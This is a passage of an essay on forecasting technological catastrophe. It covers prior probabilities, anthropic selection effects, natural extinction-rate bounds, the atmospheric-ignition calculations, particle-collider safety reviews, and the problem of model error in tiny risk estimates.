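The same rule works for catastrophes, and it shows when a record matters. A forecaster who gives the first feared technology a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity will give the next one a 1 in 1,020 chance after 20 safe ones, barely a change. One who starts at 50 percent will say 1 in 22. Their estimates still differ by a factor of 46, nearly all of it because they started with different estimates. After a million safe textbooks, they would say 1 in 1,001,000 and 1 in 1,000,002, which are practically the same.

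Only a long record can settle a disagreement between people whose starting probabilities were far apart. Davidson's method requires a forecaster to state her starting probability, so that others can dispute it, but doesn't supply one. If she knows enough about textbooks to start with a one-in-a-trillion chance that a new one causes a catastrophe, a record of a million harmless textbooks barely changes her estimate. For a new technology, she has to take the starting probability from another reference class or from some idea of how the technology could do harm.

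### Nobody left to keep the record

The clean record is also suspect because if a technology had ended humanity, nobody would be left to count it. People looking back on their history will always find that humanity survived, whether the danger was small or they were very lucky. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. It applies only to disasters that leave no observers. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would still be in the record, because billions of people would have survived it.

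Physicists and philosophers first worked through the problem for natural disasters. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years doesn't show that cosmic disasters are rare. They said our survival is consistent with the average cosmic neighbourhood being sterilised every 10,000 years, because we might have been extremely lucky so far.

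Some evidence doesn't depend on our own survival. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the last 4.6 billion years, and we would be here to notice if one had, unless its collapse had destroyed us too. This evidence can't tell us how likely vacuum decay is. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it happen elsewhere, because the first sign of it would arrive together with the destruction.

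For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation. Suppose such disasters destroy regions of space at a constant rate, with an average wait of τ. A region then survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, few regions survive long enough for planets to form late, so most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using estimates of when habitable planets form, they ruled out a τ below 2.5 billion years at 95 percent confidence and below 1.1 billion years at 99.9 percent. They summarised this as at most about one such disaster per billion years.

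*Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, a comment on their paper, objects that the argument works only if a disaster can strike a region before its planet forms. Vacuum decay can, but most other disasters on their list need a planet to destroy. Hostile robots, for instance, would be more likely to colonise existing planets than to wait aeons where one might form. If disasters strike only after a planet has formed, and observers take equally long to evolve on early and late planets, the Earth's formation date cannot show how often disasters happen. This objection to using the date for disasters in general is sound, but it matters less for the extended version of the paper, which relies on the date mainly for vacuum decay and on surviving planets and old stars for the rest.

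Even the original claim does not cover most new technology. Tegmark and Bostrom excluded disasters that people can cause only after developing certain technologies, such as nuclear weapons, engineered microbes and nanotechnology. The claim partly covers particle colliders, because nature also produces high-energy collisions.

### The anthropic shadow

The astronomer Milan Ćirković thought the selection effect also distorts estimates of disasters that people might survive. In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, Ćirković (2007) observed that we can expect a large catastrophe in the future even though we can't expect to find traces of a very recent one, since it would have prevented us from being here. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) called this missing part of the record an "anthropic shadow". For example, geologists will never find the crater of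 a 100-kilometre object that hit the Earth in the last million years, but this doesn't mean that such objects are harmless or don't exist.

Their simplest model has one possible disaster, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. It happens with probability P in each period, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

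If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 1/11, or about 9 percent. Eruptions would really occur 5.5 times as often as survivors see them. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to kill everyone. They thought the bias would be smaller where scientists have evidence from elsewhere, such as supernovae in other galaxies.

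The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that our survival is evidence against a high risk of extinction, because we would have been very unlikely to survive if the risk had been high. On his view, what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, even though we couldn't have observed our own extinction. If he is wrong, the zero-event formulas are useless for human extinction.

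Numbers make his argument easier to follow. Suppose people have lived through 11 periods, found traces of one eruption, and want to know whether the risk per period is 1/2 or 1/11. As before, each eruption has a 10 percent chance of sparing humanity.

| | If the risk is 1/2 | If the risk is 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survives 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% |
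| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a single eruption is about four times as likely if the risk is high, so anyone who looks only at this row will think the true risk exceeds the observed frequency. But the first row favours the low risk by a factor of about 280. Together the rows favour it by a factor of 72, the same factor survivors would get if they ignored the deaths and treated the eruptions as coin flips. A reply to the forum post *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* explains why. The risk affects our existence only through which eruptions happen, so once we know which ones happened, our existence is no further evidence about the risk.

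Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety. She would still be alive if an eruption had destroyed humanity, so her observations are not subject to a selection effect, and she would take humanity's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. The Earthlings know the same history, so they should reach the same conclusion.

Familiar cases of survivorship bias are different. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are no evidence for the diet, since he would have found some centenarians even if it were unhealthy. But if he had picked the ten at random when they were young, their all reaching 100 would be good evidence. Thomas argues that we can't assume humanity's case is like the first one just because only survivors can examine it.

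His argument persuaded several people who had assumed the shadow was real. In a forum discussion that Eli Rose (2024) opened under the same title, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a commenter called Trammell checked it against the two main theories of how to reason about our place among observers. In one of his examples, the annual risk of extinction is equally likely, at the start, to be 1/2 or 1/10. After one year of survival, both theories lower the chance of the higher risk from 50 to 36 percent. Lukas Finnveden replied that if there are two inhabited planets, one of the theories gives 38.5 percent instead, and Trammell traced the difference to a separate puzzle about how many observers will ever exist. They agreed that a real shadow would probably require comparing ourselves only with people at the same stage of history, and neither knew of anyone who had argued for doing so.

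*A Pin and a Balloon* still treats the anthropic shadow as real. It argues that if we have survived by luck, a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon. This would matter for any new project that disturbs the climate, but it depends on the reasoning that Thomas rejects.

Thomas has the better argument, at least for disasters whose risk stays constant. Trammell points out that defenders of the anthropic shadow were right that a past frequency of zero underestimates the true risk. But the same is true of rain in a place where it has never rained, so the underestimate doesn't depend on whether the event would have killed the observer. In both cases, the remedy is to use an estimate above zero, as Laplace and Jeffreys did. A forecaster can therefore count the technologies that didn't end humanity as evidence. The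 main difficulties are that there are few of them and that they differ from one another.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

The method works best where the record is long. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall applied it to natural dangers, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and causes nobody has thought of. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), so a high rate would make surviving this long very unlikely.

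They calculated that an annual extinction risk above 1 in 87,000 would make the chance of surviving 200,000 years less than 10 percent, and a risk above 1 in 14,000 would make it less than one in a million. The 3/n shortcut, which uses a 5 percent threshold, gives about 1 in 67,000, between the two bounds. If humanity's record starts two million years ago with the first members of the genus *Homo*, the 10 percent threshold gives a bound of 1 in 870,000.

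The outside view is most useful here because people who lived through those 200,000 years were exposed to any hazards that scientists haven't discovered, which a list of known hazards would leave out.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried about selection, since a species may need a long time to produce anyone able to date fossils. They modelled this step in several ways. When it could happen by chance at any time, correcting for selection changed the bounds by less than a factor of two, because in a dangerous world the few species that got that far would mostly have done so early, and so would see a short past. The bounds failed only when the step took a nearly fixed time close to 200,000 years. They found this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.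 Thomas replies that none of these models needs the correction, because it assumes that observers arose and so discards the evidence that humanity survived long enough to produce them.

The dispute has little effect on the result, which other records also support. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year for a typical species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Geologists count 18 mass extinctions in the last 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. These figures all correspond to annual rates below the bound of 1 in 87,000.

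The bound doesn't cover new technology, because our ancestors didn't face it. It applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. It can still help somewhat where people make a natural danger worse, as air travel does by spreading disease. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the chance of extinction from a natural disease at more than 1 in 1,000 per year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, and perhaps by more than 870.

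Nuclear weapons have no such baseline. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If only one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on all natural causes together. Kennedy's odds and the 1 in 1,000 are both guesses, but the record is too short to rule them out. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years without going extinct, so the upper bound on the annual risk is 3/80, or nearly 4 percent. That is 2,500 times the bound the same formula gives for natural causes.

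## Calculating the danger: atmospheric ignition and particle colliders

Some of the physicists who built the first nuclear bomb worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. There had been no earlier nuclear explosions to learn from, so the only way to find out without exploding a bomb was to calculate what would happen. Half a century later, other physicists asked whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. They could draw on past events as well as calculation, because similar collisions have been happening in nature for billions of years.

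### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how a nuclear bomb might work, and Edward Teller asked what it would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb fused enough of them, the heat might make the surrounding nitrogen fuse too, and the reaction could spread across the world. Hans Bethe, who attended the meeting and later led the theorists at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, recalled the episode in a 1991 interview, which the journalist John Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

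J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, took a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, about the danger. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men discussed it at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan and concluded that they needed more experiments. Bethe calculated that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely". But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so his answer came from theory alone.

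The best-known version of the calculation is in LA-602, a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote at Los Alamos in 1946. Konopinski had worked on the problem during the war, but the report came a year after the first test, so it may not match the reasoning physicists relied on beforehand.

Konopinski and his co-authors compared how fast fusion would produce energy in hot air with how fast the air would lose energy as radiation. They called the ratio the safety factor:

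safety factor = energy lost per second / energy produced per second

If the factor is above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the fire goes out.

Where the physics was uncertain, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" chose the assumption that exaggerated the danger. It assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse, and that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy from the most favourable rearrangement of the two nuclei. One version of the calculation even ignored the electric repulsion that keeps most nuclei from touching. The burning air would lose energy as fast nuclei passed some of theirs to the surrounding electrons. The electrons would then give off X-rays, which would escape because air is transparent to them.

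The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and the safety factor fell to about 1.6 at a little over 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. Even with pessimistic assumptions, that would be a thin margin for a reaction nobody had measured, but no bomb of the time could come close to that temperature. To reach it, a bomb would have to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air, and in a fireball that large the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with the X-rays. Bethe (1946), writing for the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, estimated that the air around an atomic bomb reached about a million degrees, roughly 1/100,000 of the temperature at which the margin was thinnest.

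LA-602 is a mechanism-based forecast, like Freitas's calculation for self-replicating machines. It concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but concedes a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way than the one it models. It calls further work highly desirable because its argument is complex and has no satisfactory experimental basis. It also warns that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination.

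Later work by other physicists strengthened the case for safety. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who took the measurements, said that for security reasons nobody told him directly what they were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked what it would take to ignite the oceans. They found that it would require 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the water contains, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to set it off.

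LA-602's list of dangerous reactions, drawn up by leading experts, left out a reaction that did take place. Neutrons from the bombs turned some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14, and by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. This reaction couldn't ignite the atmosphere or otherwise threaten it, but its effects reached the whole world.

### Stars as past cases

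Bethe also used a rudimentary outside view in his 1946 article. The elements abundant in air and water are also abundant in stars, and the centres of ordinary stars, at around 20 million degrees, are much hotter than the air around a bomb. If those elements reacted readily at such temperatures, stars would already have used them up or would be producing far more energy than they do. A typical reaction between hydrogen and carbon in the Sun takes several million years to consume the carbon, which is far too slow for an explosion.

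Readers asked Bethe why stars can keep burning if air can't. He answered that a star is so large that its radiation takes a very long time to escape, so its centre stays hot. A bomb heats only a small volume, which loses its heat almost at once. Choosing stars as the comparison, and knowing which of their features to ignore, required the same physics as the calculation. Bethe also admitted that astronomers' claims about temperatures inside stars were partly theory, so he offered the stars only as supplementary evidence.

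Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, was harder to reassure. Before the Navy's nuclear tests in the Pacific in 1946, he wrote to Bethe that even the best human mind can't imagine everything that might happen when people "push far into new territory". He worried that an underwater explosion might ignite the sea, though he admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He argued that experts who explore something new tend to miss things, but he didn't name a reaction that Bethe had missed. The carbon-14 supports his argument, but it doesn't show how likely a missed effect is to end the world.

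### Compton's three in a million

There is only poor evidence for the common claim that the physicists put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million before going ahead. People who want a similar calculation for AI still cite the figure.

The story comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *American Weekly* in 1959. As Kent (2003) retells it in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Compton had decided to stop the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculation gave slightly less. In Horgan's version, the odds were slightly less than "one in three million", which is nine times smaller. One of the two retellings presumably has the numbers reversed.

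Bethe rejected the figure, but his explanations of it varied. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance whatever of igniting the atmosphere. In 1991 he told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations, which would explain why Compton went on worrying after the theorists had stopped. When Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked him about the figure through a colleague in 2000, Bethe said that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

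Kent thinks Compton probably did say something of the kind, since he could easily have corrected Buck and apparently never did. But any such figure can't have come from anything like LA-602, which gives no probability and no numbers from which to calculate one. A safety factor of 1.6 means that there is no disaster if the assumptions hold, but it doesn't measure how likely they are to hold.

So the figure isn't evidence of how dangerous the first test was. If the interview is accurate, the figure may indicate how much risk Compton would have accepted. According to Buck, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, but he was evidently prepared to take that risk at odds of three in a million. The scientists at the test seem to have taken the matter lightly. Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Bethe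 told Horgan that he never thought about it that morning, because he was worried that a part he had helped design wouldn't work and the bomb would fizzle.

### What people feared from colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader who asked whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this wasn't credible, but he mentioned another possibility, strangelets, and compared them to ice-nine, a fictional substance that freezes any ocean it touches. Newspapers reported the story, and Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

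Their report, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considers three ways the machine might destroy the Earth:

- It could make a tiny black hole that swallows the matter around it.
- It could set off vacuum decay, the destructive change in empty space.
- It could make a strangelet that converts ordinary matter into more of itself.

The black hole was the easiest to dismiss. On a scale where 1 means that gravity is as strong as the force that holds nuclei together, gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10⁻²². Jaffe and colleagues thought some of the public's anxiety came from confusing total energy with concentrated energy. Hitting a fastball involves far more energy than any RHIC collision, but that energy is spread over the whole ball.

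Most of the report was about strangelets. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Some theorists had suggested that matter containing a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable, and a strangelet would be a small lump of it. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would gather electrons and behave like an ordinary nucleus, but a negatively charged one would attract nuclei and absorb them. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, described how such a strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth and consume the planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius.

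This could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, the lumps had a negative charge, and the collider could make them. Jaffe and colleagues gave reasons to doubt each of these conditions. They knew of no plausible reason for the charge to be negative, let alone a plausible way for a collider to make such a lump, since collisions between gold nuclei are so violent that they should tear a fragile object apart. They thought these arguments were enough to rule out a disaster. But physicists can't calculate the properties of strange matter precisely, and many readers wanted something other than theory.

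### Nature's own experiments

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, mostly the nuclei of atoms. Some have far more energy than any machine can give a particle, and cosmic rays have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars ever since those bodies formed. If such collisions could start a disaster, they should have started one by now. Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument in 1983 to show that colliders were unlikely to set off vacuum decay. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's had taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. Jaffe and colleagues divided the second number by the first and concluded that the chance of RHIC triggering vacuum decay was at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

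The same argument became the main public defence of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the larger machine that the European laboratory CERN built near Geneva. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compared the LHC's planned collisions with those that cosmic rays had already caused on Earth. The LHC's two main detectors would each record about 10¹⁷ proton collisions. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least as much usable energy as an LHC collision have hit the Earth since it formed.

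| Where cosmic rays struck | Complete LHC programmes so far |
|---|---|
| The Earth | About 100,000 |
| The Sun | About 1 billion |
| All stars in the visible universe | About 10³¹ |

This is an outside view, and a much stronger one than any list of past technologies could provide. Unlike Hanson and Yudkowsky with AI, physicists have a tested theory of what matters in a particle collision. Two protons that collide at a given energy behave the same way in a tunnel near Geneva as high in the atmosphere, so the comparison doesn't rely on a surface resemblance. The record is also very long. If the only safe cases were the 100,000 on Earth, the 3/n formula would allow a risk of up to 3 in 100,000 for the LHC, which is far too high to accept. Including the stars makes the bound too small to worry about. The evidence from distant stars also largely avoids the observation selection effect.

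A theory was still necessary to put the cases in one class, though, and the theory also identified a way in which they differ.

### The problem of slow debris

When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, a fast particle strikes one at rest, and whatever the collision makes keeps moving at close to the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so some of the products may be nearly at rest. Dar and colleagues saw that this difference could undermine the comparison. A strangelet speeding through the Moon would probably break up when it hit another nucleus, but a slow one drifting out of RHIC's detectors into the magnets and concrete would have a fair chance of surviving and coming to rest. It could then start absorbing nuclei. So the Moon might have survived billions of years of strangelets only because they were all moving too fast to do any harm.

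Dar and colleagues looked for natural collisions that produce slow debris and found them in empty space, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet nearly head-on. Magnetic fields would hold any slow strangelets inside the galaxy, and new stars would sweep them up as they formed. A dangerous strangelet would consume the star around it, releasing more energy than a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often cosmic rays can make dangerous strangelets. From this limit, Dar and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year on the risk from RHIC.

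Other physicists soon found a gap in the new argument. If strangelets lasted only a little longer than a ten-millionth of a second, those made in space would decay long before they reached a star, but one made at RHIC might still have time to start a disaster. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that this would remove the bound, but replied that losing the bound would not make a disaster any more likely, and that they had never regarded the astronomical evidence as the main argument.

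The supernova argument was also much weaker for the next machine, the LHC. Dar and colleagues calculated that it gave a margin about 50,000 times smaller for the LHC's collisions of lead nuclei than for RHIC, which would put the bound at around 1 in 10,000 a year. By 2008, however, Ellis and colleagues could use several years of results from RHIC to improve the inside view of the LHC. The particles produced at RHIC fitted a simple model in which a collision behaves like a very hot gas. According to this model, the LHC would be even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets.

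### White dwarfs and black holes

For the LHC, the public worried more about black holes. Wilczek had ruled them out at existing colliders in 1999, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. If space has extra dimensions too small to notice, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might make microscopic black holes. A CERN group answered in 2003 that these black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, the process by which Stephen Hawking predicted black holes lose mass. Most physicists believe in Hawking radiation, but no experiment has detected it.

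In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) asked what would happen if that belief were wrong. They gave several arguments, each of which applies if the one before it fails.

They first argued that a black hole made in a collider would evaporate. In quantum theory, an object will decay unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law protects a black hole made from ordinary particles. It should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

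If a black hole made at the LHC somehow lasted, it would probably carry an electric charge, because the particles that formed it do. The Earth would stop a charged black hole, even a very fast one made by a cosmic ray. Such black holes would therefore have been collecting inside the Earth and the Sun for billions of years without doing any harm. Only a stable black hole with no charge could be a new danger, since a fast one made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth, while a slow one from the LHC might stay. But black holes are thought to lose their charge by a process very similar to Hawking radiation, so it is hard to see how one could lose its charge and not evaporate.

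Giddings and Mangano then supposed that this happened anyway and calculated how fast the black hole would grow. The growth rate depends on the distance at which gravity switches from its stronger, extra-dimensional form to the familiar one. If this distance is below about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), the Sun would die before the black hole consumed the Earth. If the distance is larger, the black hole might consume the Earth sooner, but black holes made by cosmic rays would then already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars. These remains of dead stars are so dense that they would stop even a fast, uncharged black hole. Astronomers see some that are at least a billion years old, which rules out distances above about 15 ångströms. The two arguments overlap between 15 and 200 ångströms, so together they cover every possible distance.

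They assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars, deliberately exaggerating the danger, as Konopinski and his co-authors had. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". This is the most thorough of the collider arguments. It restores the outside view by using dense stars as the reference class, since the difference in speed doesn't matter there, but it took pages of detailed physics to show that this class was the right one.

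### How small does the risk have to be?

A bound of two in a hundred million sounds like safety. Kent pointed out that it looks different when we multiply it by the number of people who would die. With six billion people on the Earth, as there were then, a probability p of killing everyone gives an expected 6,000,000,000 × p deaths. These are the bounds that the two groups derived for ten years of RHIC, with their deaths worked out in the same way:

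| Source and assumptions | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues, fast destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious case | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious case | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

No government would have let RHIC start if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. Kent argued that a risk at the level of the bound is at least as bad, because people usually consider a gamble on a very large loss worse than a certain loss equal to its average. The figures are only upper bounds, and Kent thought the true risk was probably zero. He objected to physicists' claims that the bounds were reassuring enough on their own.

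Some of the physicists who assessed RHIC's safety badly misjudged what their risk bounds implied. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues described bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the expected number of disasters over that time is one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 percent.

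Kent later guessed how the first of these mistakes came about. On the most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The chance that the Moon would survive all of them is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero, and the Moon is still there. That does refute a certain disaster. But if p is the probability that RHIC causes a disaster, the Moon's chance of surviving is

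P(Moon survives) = e^(−10,000 p)

If p is 1 in 10,000, this is e⁻¹, or 37 percent. The Moon's survival is strong evidence against a large risk but hardly any against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

Jaffe and colleagues removed the comforting remarks after Kent criticised them, and in the revised version they say they don't attempt to decide what risk is acceptable. Kent believed that the US government had approved the start of RHIC partly based on the original version, and he found that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it in April 2003. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. He doesn't seem to have explained why, and this multiplication is standard in analysing other risks.

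Kent based his own limit on British rules for nuclear waste, which allowed a risk of about one in a million a year of killing a handful of people. To be consistent with those rules, he argued, an experiment that might kill everyone should carry a risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If we count the people who would otherwise live during the next billion years, the limit drops to 10⁻²². One objection he considered is that the calculation leaves out the benefits of the research. He agreed that these might justify a somewhat higher risk, though a laboratory that relies on the benefits can't also call the risk negligible. Another objection is that an asteroid could kill us all anyway, with a probability of perhaps one in a billion a year, so a smaller risk hardly matters. Kent replied that nobody excuses a factory that kills people on the grounds that everyone will die of something.

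His point about bounds is right, and it applies to any record in which the event has never happened. The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ is less useful, because no one could show that an experiment's risk is that low. A scientist who claims a probability that small has to be almost perfectly sure of her own reasoning.

### When the calculation itself is wrong

Suppose a careful report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a reader shouldn't simply adopt the figure. It is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake. This possibility is called model error. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

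P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X | A), which here is one in a billion. Suppose that the reader gives the argument a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that she would put the risk at 1 in 1,000 if it were. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

This is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe happened, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report rather than bad luck. The same holds if the reported probability is zero, since that only makes the first term zero.

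The correction matters only for very small probabilities. Adding one in a million to a reported risk of 10 percent makes no practical difference. But someone who is only 99 percent sure of a safety argument can't use it to reduce her estimate of the risk by more than a factor of 100, however small the calculated probability.

Ord and colleagues looked at how often scientific papers fail to find out how often arguments do. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database, but one model gives a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the best journals. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, although they know that a patient's life may depend on the correct dose. For more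 than 30 years, biologists believed that human cells have 48 chromosomes rather than 46.

These rates show that 1 in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of some error, but they don't show how often an error changes the conclusion. Many of the statistical mistakes were in rounding or copying, and most of the data come from medicine, where the evidence is noisier than in physics. Kent's paper had an error that none of its arguments depended on. He had copied a figure wrongly from the RHIC review, which doubled one of the bounds, and the mistake was in print for more than a decade before he corrected it in 2015.

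Physicists have also made mistakes that mattered. Ord and colleagues sort them into errors in the theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculation. Their example of a bad model is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that Los Alamos tested in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

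The designers were among the best physicists in the world and knew how much was at stake, but they were wrong by a factor of two to four. An error of that size would have erased LA-602's safety factor of 1.6, though it would have made no difference at the temperatures real bombs produce in air, where the margin was many times larger. A large margin protects against ordinary calculation mistakes, but less so against a reaction nobody has thought of.

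The collider arguments were long enough that a mistake in them could be far more probable than the catastrophe they assessed. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the paper by Dar and colleagues. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of an error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk the paper calculated. They also mention that RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case, which ignored the observation selection effect. If Thomas is right about that effect, though, the omission was a minor flaw.

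The black hole argument gives a better example. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how the reason for thinking colliders safe kept changing. At first it was that colliders can't make black holes, then that the black holes would evaporate, and then that white dwarfs would have died if such black holes were dangerous. Physicists concluded each time that colliders were safe, even though the original argument had failed. An outsider could suspect that they had already made up their minds, but people also change their arguments in this way when a conclusion is true and they are still working out the best way to prove it.

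### How dangerous is a flawed argument?

Several objections to the method are easy to answer. When the reported risk is one in a billion, uncertainty is more likely to raise the reader's estimate than lower it, because almost any other figure she might adopt is higher. No argument can be certain, but independent arguments help because all of them would have to fail together. Giddings and Mangano's paper, which Ord and colleagues praise, is a good example. The method also applies to doubts about the method itself. If there is a 90 percent chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and the reader should have believed the original one in a billion, the 10 percent chance that they are right still raises her estimate to about one in ten million.

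The harder problem is the risk if the argument is flawed, P(X | not A). Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it, and the result depends on it almost completely. Here is the same report, with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
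| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A flaw in a proof of safety isn't evidence of danger. When the original argument that black holes posed no danger failed, that didn't mean the LHC had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world. Someone whose safety argument fails has to go back to the estimate of the risk she would have made without it. The formula requires that estimate but doesn't provide it.

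Ord and colleagues run into this when they address the objection that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that a falling pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. That is sensible, but it amounts to setting P(X | not A) by thinking about mechanisms. A defender of the LHC could say the same about the collider, but physicists had published specific ways in which a collider might destroy the world before other physicists explained why they wouldn't work.

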